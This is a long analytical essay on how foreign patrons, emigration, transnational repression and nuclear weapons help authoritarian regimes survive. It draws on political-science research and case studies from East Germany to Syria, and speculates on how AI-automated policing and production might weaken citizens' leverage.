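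Treating people decently might cost much less than that. At these rates an economy would grow a hundredfold in about 25 years, and 1% of its output would then equal everything it produces today. If a state spent 1% of its output on its people and reinvested the rest, its economy would be only 3% smaller after twenty years than that of a rival that spent nothing on them. So a democracy whose citizens kept control of the machines could probably afford to look after them, even in a hostile world. A dictator could afford it too, but foreign competition would give him no reason to.

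Drago and Laine propose keeping people useful instead, by developing AI that augments human workers and spreading control of it more widely. That would preserve more of the old bargain, but it would be hard to sustain under intense rivalry if fully automated states were stronger, because each government would be tempted to automate before its neighbours did.

Until now, extreme cruelty has usually weakened states. After the Khmer Rouge's killings and purges, Vietnam's army needed only about two weeks to reach Phnom Penh. A regime with automated farms, factories and weapons could carry out similar killings and purges without becoming easier to invade.

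## Foreign patrons that keep regimes in power

A regime too weak to survive by itself may last for decades if a stronger state protects it. A black knight is a foreign patron that shields a regime from outside pressure with money, arms, trade or diplomatic cover. It may do so to secure a naval base or a vote at the United Nations, or because it fears that a revolt next door will spread.

The term "black knight" comes from research on sanctions, where the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott used it for a third country that helps the target. The latest edition of their study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 episodes and compares the results for targets with and without foreign help. According to *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In*, most studies find that such helpers make little difference,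 but nearly all of those studies use the economists' 1990 measure, which records only whether a target had help. It does not distinguish a patron that lends billions from one that sends a little grain, or show when the help began and ended.

### Leverage and linkage

In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) applied the term to more than sanctions. They asked why some regimes that held real but unfair elections became democracies after the Cold War while others did not. Their explanation combined the strength of the ruling party and the state with the influence of the West, which they divided into two factors.

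Leverage is a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, which is high in a small country that lives on Western loans and low in one with nuclear weapons, oil or a huge market. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and the organisations they lead. These ties include trade, treaties, students abroad, emigrants, journalists and businesses with Western partners. Because of them, foreigners hear about abuses quickly, and many people inside the country would suffer if it became isolated.

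An earlier article by the same two political scientists, *International Linkage and Democratization*, concludes that leverage, such as diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid, was rarely enough to democratize a country by itself, and that linkage had a more consistent effect. Black knights can cancel leverage much more easily than linkage. A Russian loan, for example, can replace a Western one, but it does little for a minister whose children and savings are in London.

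Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes from the early 1990s. *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, a review of their book, reports that fifteen democratized, nineteen stayed as they were and one, Russia, became fully authoritarian. All 35 had begun with elections that the opposition thought it might win, so few of them were entrenched at the start, and their results are weaker evidence about regimes without such elections. The Western dominance of the 1990s had also strongly discouraged open dictatorship in most states, but Levitsky and Way (2020) accept in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* that this dominance has waned.

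### What patrons supply

Money protects a ruler mainly from his own supporters, who may desert him if he cannot pay them. *Ties to the Rest* (Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz, 2017) describes how this worked in Egypt. In July 2013 the army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. About a week later Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait announced $12 billion in aid. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had promised Egypt $7 billion in 2011 but withheld most or all of it while Morsi governed, which suggests that patrons who fund dictatorships can also weaken a democracy by withholding aid.

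Trade gives domestic elites a similar reason to stay loyal. Russia offered Viktor Yanukovych's government in Ukraine favourable trade terms and made it clear that these might end if the regime changed. Businessmen who profited from the terms therefore stood to lose if he fell.

Arms and troops from a foreign patron help a regime against rebels and invaders. Foreign soldiers can also help without fighting, by guarding airports and ministries so that the regime's own units can deal with crowds.

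A veto in the UN Security Council blocks collective sanctions and makes it harder for other states to intervene lawfully. The officers who seized power in Haiti in 1991 had few autocratic allies, and UN-authorised measures helped to force them out. Robert Mugabe's regime in Zimbabwe had many such allies, and Russia and China vetoed the UN sanctions that Western governments proposed against it in 2008.

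Patrons also send friendly election observers, whose approval is meant to reassure officials that the world will accept the result, but this is a weak form of help. Observers from a Russian-led group of former Soviet states approved Ukraine's presidential vote in November 2004, yet crowds filled Kyiv and the supreme court annulled the result.

Finally, regimes teach each other how to control protest. In 2011, Syria's rulers drew on Iran's experience, and Belarus and Venezuela have learned from Russia and China. This help lets rulers deal with unrest before they need a patron's troops or veto.

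Democracies are patrons too. The United States gave Egypt military aid for decades under Hosni Mubarak. When protests threatened him in 2011, the Saudi king told President Obama that Saudi Arabia would replace the American money if Washington withdrew it, which made the threat to cut aid much less effective.

### Ties between autocracies

Most research on black knights covers a few powerful patrons. Tansey and colleagues asked whether ordinary ties among autocracies also help autocratic regimes survive. They studied 250 such regimes between 1949 and 2008, as listed by Geddes and her co-authors. For each regime and year, they measured trade with all other autocracies as a share of the economy, migration to and from them, diplomatic missions per person, and distance from them. They estimated how each tie changed the regime's risk of breaking down, controlling for wealth, growth, the strength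 of the state, the Cold War and similar ties to democracies.

| Change of one standard deviation | Equivalent to | Fall in the risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| More trade with autocracies | 18.3% of GDP | 86% |
| More diplomatic ties | 4.6 per million people | 39% |
| More migration | 8.9% of the population | 24% |
| Less total distance from other autocracies | 186,652 km | 17% |

A regime with a 5% chance of breaking down each year has a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Cutting the annual risk by 86%, the figure for trade, raises that chance to 87%.

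Trade may not do all this, because regimes that have lasted a long time have had longer to build up trade and open embassies, so survival may cause the ties. Tansey and colleagues tested for this by comparing each year's risk with the ties of earlier years. The link with trade held for gaps of up to four years and then became too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The link with diplomatic ties disappeared at two years. The links with migration and distance still held at five years, and a regime's survival cannot change how far its country is from its friends. The effects of migration and distance are therefore more trustworthy, but they are also smaller.

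Ties to Russia and China gave regimes no extra protection. In the trade estimates, regimes that traded more with those two countries were more likely to break down, other things being equal. Because the estimates already account for trade with all autocracies, including China, this result suggests that trade with Russia and China protected regimes less than trade with other autocracies did. It does not show that such trade was harmful. Trade is also not a measure of patronage, since a country can sell a great deal of copper to China without China promising to rescue its regime.

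Tansey and colleagues studied how ties lead to help by looking at Saudi Arabia's conduct in the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Saudi Arabia supported the rulers of Bahrain, Egypt and Yemen, stayed out of Tunisia, called for a no-fly zone over Libya and backed armed rebels in Syria. In five of the six countries, how close the country's ties to Saudi Arabia were correctly predicts whether Saudi Arabia supported the ruler. The exception is Syria, where it backed the rebels despite close ties.

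Foreign support did not always determine whether a regime survived. Mubarak fell in Egypt and Ali Abdullah Saleh fell in Yemen despite Saudi support, while Bashar al-Assad held on in Syria despite Saudi opposition. Tansey and colleagues accept that the behaviour of each country's own security forces mattered a great deal. They also count Muammar Gaddafi's Libya among the regimes that did not break down, because they attribute its end to NATO's intervention rather than the uprising. That is defensible in a study of uprisings, but Libya's many ties to other autocracies did not save its regime.

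### Why Soviet clients lasted longer

In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, the political scientist Adam Casey (2020) assembled data on every autocratic client of a great power between 1946 and 2010 to test whether foreign sponsorship helps regimes survive. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with longer survival. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse.

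Casey's explanation is that the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective methods of preventing coups, while the Western powers left theirs exposed to their own officers. The Soviet methods were modeled on those of the Red Army, which had political officers in its units and secret policemen watching its commanders. Plotters in such an army could never be sure whom to trust. The United States mostly trained and equipped foreign armies as fighting forces. That may have made coups easier, since a ruler can divert money to guards he trusts but cannot take training back from his officers. In South Vietnam in 1963, American officials encouraged the generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem, a client of the United States.

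The difference may come partly from the kind of regime each side sponsored. Several Soviet clients had come to power through revolution, and revolutionary regimes were unusually durable with or without a patron. Others had Soviet troops on their soil. A patron can also stop a regime from changing when its own rulers want to change it. In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the party leader, Alexander Dubček, relaxed censorship and promised wider reforms. Soviet-led forces invaded, and the reforms ended.

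Client regimes have differed in how long they survived after a patron withdrew. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Mohammad Najibullah's government held out for three more years. It fell in April 1992, a few months after Soviet aid stopped. The American-backed republic did not outlast the withdrawal of 2021. Cuba and North Korea survived the complete loss of Soviet support. Helping a client build a loyal army can apparently protect it after the patron leaves, though Najibullah still needed outside money to pay for his.

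### Syria from 2015 to 2024

In the summer of 2015 the Assad regime was losing a civil war that had grown out of the 2011 uprising. Rebels had taken the northern city of Idlib, the Islamic State group had taken Palmyra, and Assad admitted in a speech that his army was short of men. Foreign help was already keeping him in power. Iran provided credit, officers and militias, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms, sent fighters. Russia and China had been vetoing Security Council resolutions on Syria since October 2011.

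Russian aircraft began bombing Assad's opponents on 30 September 2015. Russia supplied air power, against which the rebels had little defence, and the Syrian army and Iranian-backed militias supplied the infantry. This arrangement suited both Russia and Iran. Government forces retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016 and most of the other large cities by the end of 2018. In March 2020 Russia and Turkey, which protected the rebels in the north-west, agreed a ceasefire that left the rebels a strip of territory around Idlib.

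Assad seemed to have won, but his country was in ruins. Sanctions and a banking crisis in Lebanon had wrecked the Syrian currency, and an ordinary soldier earned at most a few tens of dollars a month. Then his patrons ran into trouble elsewhere. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and moved some of its equipment out of Syria. In the autumn of 2024, Israel killed most of Hezbollah's senior leaders and many of its fighters.

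The rebels attacked on 27 November 2024, the day a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah took effect. Aleppo fell within days. Russia carried out some air strikes, and Iran began to evacuate its personnel. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

Assad probably fell when he did because his patrons were stretched, but the collapse of his own army also contributed. Many Syrian units abandoned their positions with little or no resistance, and aircraft cannot hold a city without soldiers on the ground. Even if Russia had been at peace, it might have struggled to save an army that would not fight. Foreign support may also have helped to weaken the army. Assad refused serious compromise with his opponents or with Turkey, and he could keep refusing as long as he believed that others would rescue him.

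Russian and Iranian support kept the Syrian regime in power for about nine more years. Syrians had come close to removing it before, but they could not do so during that time. The regime's position depended on wars in Ukraine and Lebanon that it did not control.

### Bahrain, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Help arrived much faster in three other crises and cost the patrons far less. Protesters in Bahrain demanded political reform in February 2011. In mid-March, about a thousand Saudi soldiers and several hundred Emirati police crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia. Tansey and colleagues recount that the Saudis took no direct part in the repression, but that their presence freed Bahraini forces to carry it out. The Gulf monarchies also set up a $20 billion fund for Bahrain and Oman, and Bahrain used part of its share to create 20,000 jobs in the interior ministry. Saudi Arabia had its own reasons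 to act, since Bahrain's protesters were mostly Shia and the Saudi province across the water had a restive Shia minority.

Russia supported Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus without sending troops. Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in August 2020, and hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against him. Vladimir Putin congratulated him the day after the election. Later that month Putin announced that he had formed a police reserve to send if the situation got out of control, and in September he promised a loan of $1.5 billion. Belarusian police did all the beating and arresting. The reserve probably mattered most to officials and officers who were considering changing sides, because they could see from it that Lukashenko was unlikely to lose.

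Protests over fuel prices began in Kazakhstan in January 2022 and turned violent within days. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev appealed to a Russian-led military alliance, which sent about 2,500 troops to guard airports and other important sites. Tokayev ordered Kazakh forces to shoot without warning, and they put down the unrest. The foreign troops left within two weeks. Tokayev also used the crisis against rivals inside the regime, taking over the chairmanship of the security council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, and having the intelligence chief arrested.

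All three rulers still had security forces that obeyed them. Their patrons added confidence and extra manpower, which are easy to supply for a few weeks. Assad in 2024 needed a replacement for his army, and nobody could provide one quickly. These cases do not show that the regimes would have fallen without help, and those in Bahrain and Kazakhstan may well have survived.

The rulers Russia rescued also differed in what they gave it in return. Lukashenko let Russia use Belarus as a base for its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That June, Tokayev said while sharing a stage with Putin that he would not recognise the breakaway regions Russia was sponsoring in Ukraine. Kazakhstan had a large oil industry and a market in China, and Tokayev no longer needed much Russian protection.

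Foreign patrons have protected regimes better against unarmed crowds than against a great power. Venezuela's president, for example, lost office in 2026 despite his ties to Russia and China.

### Surveillance technology and AI from abroad

Facial recognition is the best-documented AI traded across borders for policing. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that China has a particular advantage in exporting this technology, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy it from China. They are especially likely to do so in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports did not show the same bias towards autocracies.

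The timing suggests that governments buy the systems to control protest. It does not show that the systems work, because a frightened government may arrest journalists and ban marches at the same time as it buys cameras. The sales are also not necessarily patronage, since a Chinese firm that sells cameras to a mayor may only want the money. Venezuela is closer to the black knight model, because Chinese firms built its surveillance networks and the Chinese state also lent its government large sums.

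As of 2026, there is good evidence that foreign suppliers help regimes watch and identify people. No regime is known to have survived an uprising because a patron lent it AI. AI systems that could take over a client regime's policing and administration, including the use of force, remain a projection.

If such AI systems arrive, patrons could need far fewer resources to help a regime. Russia could not use the same aircraft in Syria and Ukraine at the same time, but it could copy software for any number of clients. The software would also do the jobs that Assad's own people were unwilling to do at the end. This help would still have limits, because AI systems need chips and electricity, and a patron fighting its own war might take back the computing power it had lent.

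Rulers might accept that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler who relies on his own police has a 6% chance of being overthrown each year, and that a patron's AI system would cut this to 1%. If the patron withdraws the system, his chance of being overthrown rises to 50%. Accepting the system makes him safer as long as the yearly chance of withdrawal is below about 10%. But his own police would probably weaken while machines did their work. If they weakened so much that withdrawal meant certain overthrow, the chance of withdrawal would have to be below about 5%, and by then he might be unable to go back to relying on them.

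The patron could use this power without withdrawing anything, by reading the client's files or adjusting the system to overlook a rival it preferred. Conventional protectors have done worse. In December 1979 Soviet forces killed the Afghan leader Hafizullah Amin and replaced him, and some of those forces had been assigned to guard his palace. A ruler who relies on automation depends on its engineers, who would be harder to control if they lived abroad and worked for somebody else.

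Much would depend on whether the client could run the systems without the patron. If it could not, the patron would be an external check on the regime, but would serve its own interests, not the population's. A change of government in the patron's capital might then free the client's people, as the change in Moscow helped to free Eastern Europe in 1989. But the crowds in Leipzig and Prague also benefited because police and soldiers were unwilling to fire on them. If the client owned the systems and could maintain them, they would keep working even if the patron lost interest or collapsed.

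## Emigration and competition between jurisdictions

A foreign patron can send a ruler money, troops and software, but it cannot easily replace subjects who leave. People who have no chance of winning an election or a revolt can sometimes still emigrate. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action available to ordinary people in authoritarian regimes.

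The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, described two responses to a firm, organisation or country that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to try to change it, which he called voice. Exit tends to weaken voice, because people who could have led a protest may leave instead. Loyalty makes people slower to leave. For a state, exit includes moving money and skills abroad as well as emigrating.

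### When leaving disciplines a ruler

In 1956 another economist, Charles Tiebout, built a model in which exit works almost perfectly. Governments find it hard to learn which public services people want, because people can hide their wishes to avoid paying. Tiebout argued that households reveal their wishes by moving. One town has good schools and high taxes, another has neither, and each family picks the town that suits it. He assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and do not need to live near a particular job. Under these assumptions, a town that taxes heavily and provides little will lose residents.

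Tiebout had American suburbs in mind, where a national government protected the right to move. Nobody guarantees the right to move between countries. The threat of leaving restrains a ruler only if his subjects have somewhere to go, are free to leave, and he would lose something if they left.

The loss from emigration also has to be large to restrain a ruler. Suppose he takes 40% of what his subjects produce and is thinking of taking 60%. The increase raises his revenue unless the people who leave account for more than a third of production. If border guards, foreign visa rules and family ties keep the loss to a tenth of production, his revenue rises by 35%.

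Money usually moves more easily than people. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that an owner of capital can leave a country that taxes him too heavily. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that competition among governments for business, investment and productive workers limits excessive taxes and rewards better economic policy. But rulers can obstruct capital too. China, for example, generally lets each resident buy only $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year. Investors who want low taxes and secure contracts may be content with a government that jails journalists, so competition for capital probably restrains confiscation more than it restrains repression.

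### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany is the best test of whether emigration limits a regime, because its people always had somewhere to go. West Germany gave citizenship to any East German who arrived, and the two countries shared a language. The number who left therefore depended mainly on how hard the border was to cross.

About 2.7 million people left from 1949 to 1961, equal to roughly 15% of the 1949 population. The young and well educated were especially likely to go, and officials warned that the losses endangered the country's industrial plans.

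In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, alarmed partly by the departures, ordered the East German government to ease its pressure on farmers and small businesses. Workers whose production quotas stayed high then went on strike, and Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. People kept leaving, and the losses hurt the government so badly that in August 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

The Berlin Wall did not end emigration completely. Between 1962 and 1988 the East German government let out about 25,000 people a year, around a ninth of the earlier annual average. These authorised departures outnumbered illegal ones by more than five to one. Many of those who left were pensioners, who cost the state money and did little work.

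From the mid-1970s the government also used emigration to get rid of opponents. A random sample of 540 East Berlin application files from the 1980s shows that officials were significantly more likely to approve applicants who had engaged in active opposition. They also tried to keep people with valuable skills, such as doctors and nurses.

This policy could have encouraged people to protest just to get a visa. The authorities reduced that risk by punishing applicants, who might lose their jobs, come under surveillance or go to prison. Only the most determined persisted, and they were the people the regime most wanted to lose. Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi secret police, asked his colleagues why political prisoners should stay when "they are eating our food". West Germany even paid ransoms for some of them.

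In 1984 the government let out tens of thousands of people at once. Opposition groups lost so many members that some temporarily stopped functioning. But applications to leave quadrupled, and the government tightened its policy again.

A partly open border can be worse for those who remain than a fully open or fully closed one. A ruler has to give people reasons to stay if everyone can leave, and a fully closed border keeps in the boldest people, who may organise. East Germany's rulers used a partly open border to keep most of their workforce while sending many of their critics abroad.

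### The flight and protests of 1989

The arrangement broke down in September 1989, when Hungary, another communist state, stopped enforcing it and let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Thousands more took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague. About 340,000 people, roughly 2% of East Germany's population, moved to West Germany that year.

Protest grew at the same time. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann recounts that people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Wall opened.

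These events led Hirschman (1993) to revise his account of how exit and voice interact. People had experienced them mainly as alternatives, but in 1989 emigration and protest worked together to bring down the regime. Leaving had been a private decision, but West German television, which most East Germans could watch, was now showing crowded trains and embassy gardens. Viewers could see how many others were unhappy and that their government had lost control of its borders. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out. Others replied that they were staying, which may have alarmed the authorities more.

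Differences between East German districts suggest that emigration helps protest only up to a point. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, builds on his 2003 comparison, with Hyojoung Kim, of emigration and protest across these districts. He argues that departures at first encouraged those left behind to protest, but that very heavy emigration weakened protest by breaking up the groups of friends and colleagues who might have organised it.

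Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose a town has 100 people who might organise a protest. If ten leave and a fifth of the rest act, the town has 18 organisers. If forty leave and the shock moves half of the rest to act, it has 30. If eighty leave, it has only 18 even if nine-tenths of the rest act.

The effect of emigration also seems to have depended on its speed. Places that had lost more people during the 1980s tended to have smaller protests in 1989. A slow loss of critics gave the remaining residents no sudden signal that the regime was failing. The flight of 1989 gave them that signal, and it happened too quickly for the government to choose who left.

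Even so, emigration alone did not bring down the regime. If Soviet troops had intervened or the security forces in Leipzig had fired on the crowds, the flight might have ended as it did in 1961, with the border closed and the same rulers still in power.

### When departures help the rulers

Hirschman knew from his own life that emigration can harm those who stay. He was one of the young Jews who left Germany after Hitler took power, and Heins (2020) quotes his recollection that they left "a severely weakened [Jewish] community behind". Hirschman added that effective voice was no longer possible for anyone, but he thought a repressed sense of guilt might be the true origin of his book.

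Cuba has repeatedly used emigration to relieve pressure. In 1980 about 10,000 people crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana. Fidel Castro's government opened the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 Cubans sailed to the United States within months. The government let the people from the embassy go, along with thousands of current and former political prisoners and some people whose care it no longer wanted to pay for. Neighbours and officials harassed many of those who applied to leave. Cuban exiles later became an influential lobby in Washington but did not dislodge the regime.

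A larger wave of emigration followed the protests of July 2021, which were Cuba's biggest in decades. Nicaragua dropped its visa requirement for Cubans that November, which opened a land route north. Cuba's official population fell from about 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to about 9.7 million three years later. The country lost workers it badly needed, but protests in those three years were smaller than in 2021.

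Russia mostly kept its borders open after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By most estimates, well over half a million people left that year and stayed abroad, many of them opposed to the war or unwilling to fight in it. Their departure removed a large group of potential protesters from Moscow and St Petersburg. The Kremlin has also pushed out critics who wanted to stay, such as the opposition politician Ilya Yashin, who complained that he was expelled against his will when it sent him to Germany in the prisoner exchange of August 2024. It tried much harder to keep IT specialists, whose skills it needed.

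These cases do not show that emigration saved either regime, since both also jailed opponents and controlled the news. In *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, Miller and Peters (2018) looked for a general pattern in fifty years of migration between pairs of countries. Counts of actual departures would have been misleading because a collapsing regime drives people out. They therefore used geography and social and economic conditions to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each country and where they would go.

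They found that autocracies are more likely to become democratic if a disproportionate share of their emigrants go to democracies, because these emigrants see how a democracy works and pass on what they have learned. They also found that autocrats respond to this danger by restricting emigration. But when more people are expected to leave for economic reasons, the regime is more likely to survive and its emigration policy tends to be freer. Such emigrants send money home and attract trade and investment, and their departure can leave a more loyal population.

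Other evidence is mixed. *Emigration and democracy*, which covers a large sample of developing countries, reports that emigration increases democracy and economic freedom at home. The effect of skilled emigration is ambiguous, since education also promotes democracy and skilled emigrants take theirs with them. *Mass Emigration and the Erosion of Liberal Democracy* (Auer and Schaub 2024) links large-scale emigration to democratic decline. The effect on a regime seems to depend heavily on who leaves and where they settle, which gives rulers good reason to control both.

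### Reaching emigrants abroad

Emigrants can still publish, raise money and lobby foreign governments. Many regimes therefore pursue them across borders, a practice known as transnational repression. The latest count by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, records 126 physical incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014 (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026, *Collaboration and Resistance*). At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total, have tried to silence critics abroad in that period. *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, also from Freedom House, reports that 30 did so in 2025, with China, Vietnam and Russia responsible for the most cases.

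The figures include assassinations and kidnappings, but more than three-quarters of the incidents in 2025 were detentions (49) or unlawful deportations (48), which usually require help from the country where the exile lives. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for over a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. Kenya admitted that its police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024.

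At least eleven of the 2025 cases involved notices circulated through Interpol, which national police forces use to share information. Interpol has 45 staff to review more than 10,000 arrest requests a year, and it generally presumes that member governments make their accusations in good faith.

Democracies seldom help a foreign secret service directly, but their immigration systems can have a similar effect. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan report that the United States deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter in 2025, and that Russia arrested both on arrival. The United States also sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran, including people who had taken part in protests.

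The Freedom House count is small compared with the millions of people living outside the autocracies they came from. But it covers only direct physical incidents, not hacking or most threats against relatives at home. One kidnapping can also frighten a whole community. AI could make hacking and threats more common. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* cites an American intelligence assessment that governments are likely to use generative AI against exiles. According to the same assessment, at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. With software that could translate and read everything an exile community posts, a government would need far fewer agents than the Stasi used to watch East Germans in the West.

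### Travel limits on AI specialists

China has begun to treat AI researchers much as it treats nuclear scientists, whose travel it has long restricted. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first publicly reported case to March 2025, when staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, began handing in their passports. Around then, the authorities reportedly warned prominent AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. They feared that researchers might reveal secrets, that American companies might acquire Chinese technology, or that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips.

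By May 2026 the restrictions had spread to other private firms. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that founders, researchers and executives in strategically important AI work need official approval to go abroad. Exactly who needed approval was unclear. The previous month China had demanded that the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company.

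In September the limits were extended to some specialists' families. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. This would give an executive who is allowed to travel a strong reason to come back.

The accounts of passports and family permits come largely from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and the Chinese industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that related public regulations, in force since 15 September, allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

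China's leaders evidently think that losing these people would hurt. In Tiebout's model, that would give the specialists bargaining power, and they may well receive high pay and good laboratories. But, as East Germany did in 1961, the state has also stopped the people it values most from leaving without permission. Such rules can backfire if young engineers emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

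### What AI would leave of exit

If machines could do most work, rulers would no longer lose money when most emigrants left. Suppose a worker produces 100 units a year, pays 40 in tax and costs the state 15 in services and policing. The ruler loses 25 units a year if that worker leaves. If machines reduce the value of the worker's output to 20, the same tax rate raises only 8, and the ruler gains 7 a year when the worker leaves.

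A ruler in that position might let most people leave. Emigration could still save millions of them, as it saved many of the Jews who left Germany in the 1930s, but the threat of it would not persuade him to treat those who stayed better. He would still want to keep the few engineers he relied on, but they would have little reason to bargain for everyone else.

Investors might keep some leverage for longer. A company choosing where to build its next data centre could avoid a country whose ruler confiscates property. But once it had built the centre, it could not easily move the chips and power plants. If the state owned the machines, it would have even less need to please investors.

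Automation could also remove the border guards who might let people leave. On the night of 9 November 1989, thousands of East Berliners gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing after a confused announcement about new travel rules. The officer in charge, Harald Jäger, got no useful orders from his superiors and eventually decided to open the gate himself. A system of cameras, drones and locked gates would have no officer who could make that decision, unless its engineers had given somebody the power to override it.

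Governments have already automated part of the decision about who may leave. Under a Russian law passed in April 2023, a man may not leave the country once a call-up notice for him appears in an electronic register. He can still try to cross the border where there is no checkpoint, but better surveillance would make that harder.

The countries that emigrants hope to enter may matter more than any of this technology. East Germans could count on West German citizenship, and few other people fleeing a dictatorship have had such a guarantee. In July 1938, representatives of 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss Jewish refugees, and almost none of them agreed to admit many more. Today's rich democracies admit some migrants because employers need them. If AI made foreign workers less useful, that reason would disappear at the same time as the ruler's reason for keeping them from leaving.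 A very rich automated democracy could support refugees at little cost, but whether it did would depend on its voters.

### No other country to move to

People could not emigrate to escape an oppressive world government, because it would rule every destination. Somin argues that "voting with one's feet" is in some ways better than voting in elections. One ballot almost never decides who governs, so most people have little reason to study politics. Someone choosing where to live has good reason to become informed, because their choice actually determines which government they live under.

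Somin accepts that a world state might also remove the national barriers that now keep most would-be migrants out. People could then choose among provinces with different taxes, schools and local laws, which would resemble Tiebout's suburbs more closely than today's world does. But the provinces would compete only over what the central government left to them, and people who moved between them would still be under its rule. Somin also notes that many governments tolerate or enforce barriers to internal migration. China long used household registration to keep farmers out of its cities, and a world government could do something similar everywhere.

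If a world government replaced separate countries, people whom no foreign country will admit now would lose little, and might gain if they could move freely between provinces. The main losers would be people who could have escaped abroad, such as dissidents, persecuted minorities and the engineers a ruler most wants to keep. Others would lose too, because exiles can publish what a regime censors at home, and under a world government they would have nowhere safe to do it.

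## Whether AI could make a regime safe from outside challengers

A regime may be able to make itself safe from its neighbours without getting rid of them. To be completely safe from outsiders, the regime would have to be impossible to conquer, able to manage without foreign goods and skills, and able to keep up with the rest of the world. A regime can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. North Korea, for example, has become very hard to invade, but it gets most of its imports from China and is one of the poorest countries in Asia.

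### What nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons are the surest known protection against invasion. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain why in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025. A state deters attackers by having a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. When two states both have it, wealth and armies matter less than which side cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of nuclear war for it. Rulers usually care about nothing more than staying in power, so their nuclear threats are most believable when a foreign army is trying to overthrow them.

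North Korea shows how much nuclear weapons can offset economic weakness. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they have very little ability to make it give way on anything it considers important. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for at least 30 more.

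In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had stopped short of building a nuclear bomb. Three weeks into the war, Kim Jong Un told North Korea's parliament that a "nuclear shield" now protected the country. *The Iran war will provoke a new nuclear age* (Stallard, 2026) calls his address a victory speech. North Korean diplomats have long cited Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya as examples of what happens to countries without nuclear weapons. American officials seem to accept this account of Kim's motives. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in November that Kim wanted the weapons for the survival of his regime rather than for conquest (Jooheon Kim, 2026, *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival*).

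Kim has also tried to make his own assassination pointless. In *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's*, Kuhn (2026) describes a 2022 law under which the country would automatically retaliate with all its nuclear weapons if an enemy killed the top leadership. In March 2026 the parliament added this plan to the constitution. Joel Wit, a former State Department official, writes that earlier American presidents considered killing North Korea's leaders but dropped the idea because it might start a nuclear or conventional war.

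Nuclear weapons have probably made an American attack on North Korea much less likely, but the risk of a conventional war already made the regime an unattractive target. North Korea has a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul and has had a defence treaty with China since 1961. Nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006.

Nuclear weapons also fail to deter many attacks. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, including some connected with its nuclear forces, that Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and that India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025. But none of these attackers could march on the other side's capital, which is the threat a regime most needs to deter.

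Nuclear weapons do little to protect a regime from its own people. GZERO Media's *North Korea's nuclear bet paid off* leaves open whether the Kim dynasty can survive a fourth-generation leader, who may be Kim's teenage daughter. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed, but they were no use against voters, strikers or nationalist parliaments. Obedient machines might have been more useful. A regime with a secure nuclear arsenal and an automated police force would have the means to deter foreign armies and suppress crowds at home.

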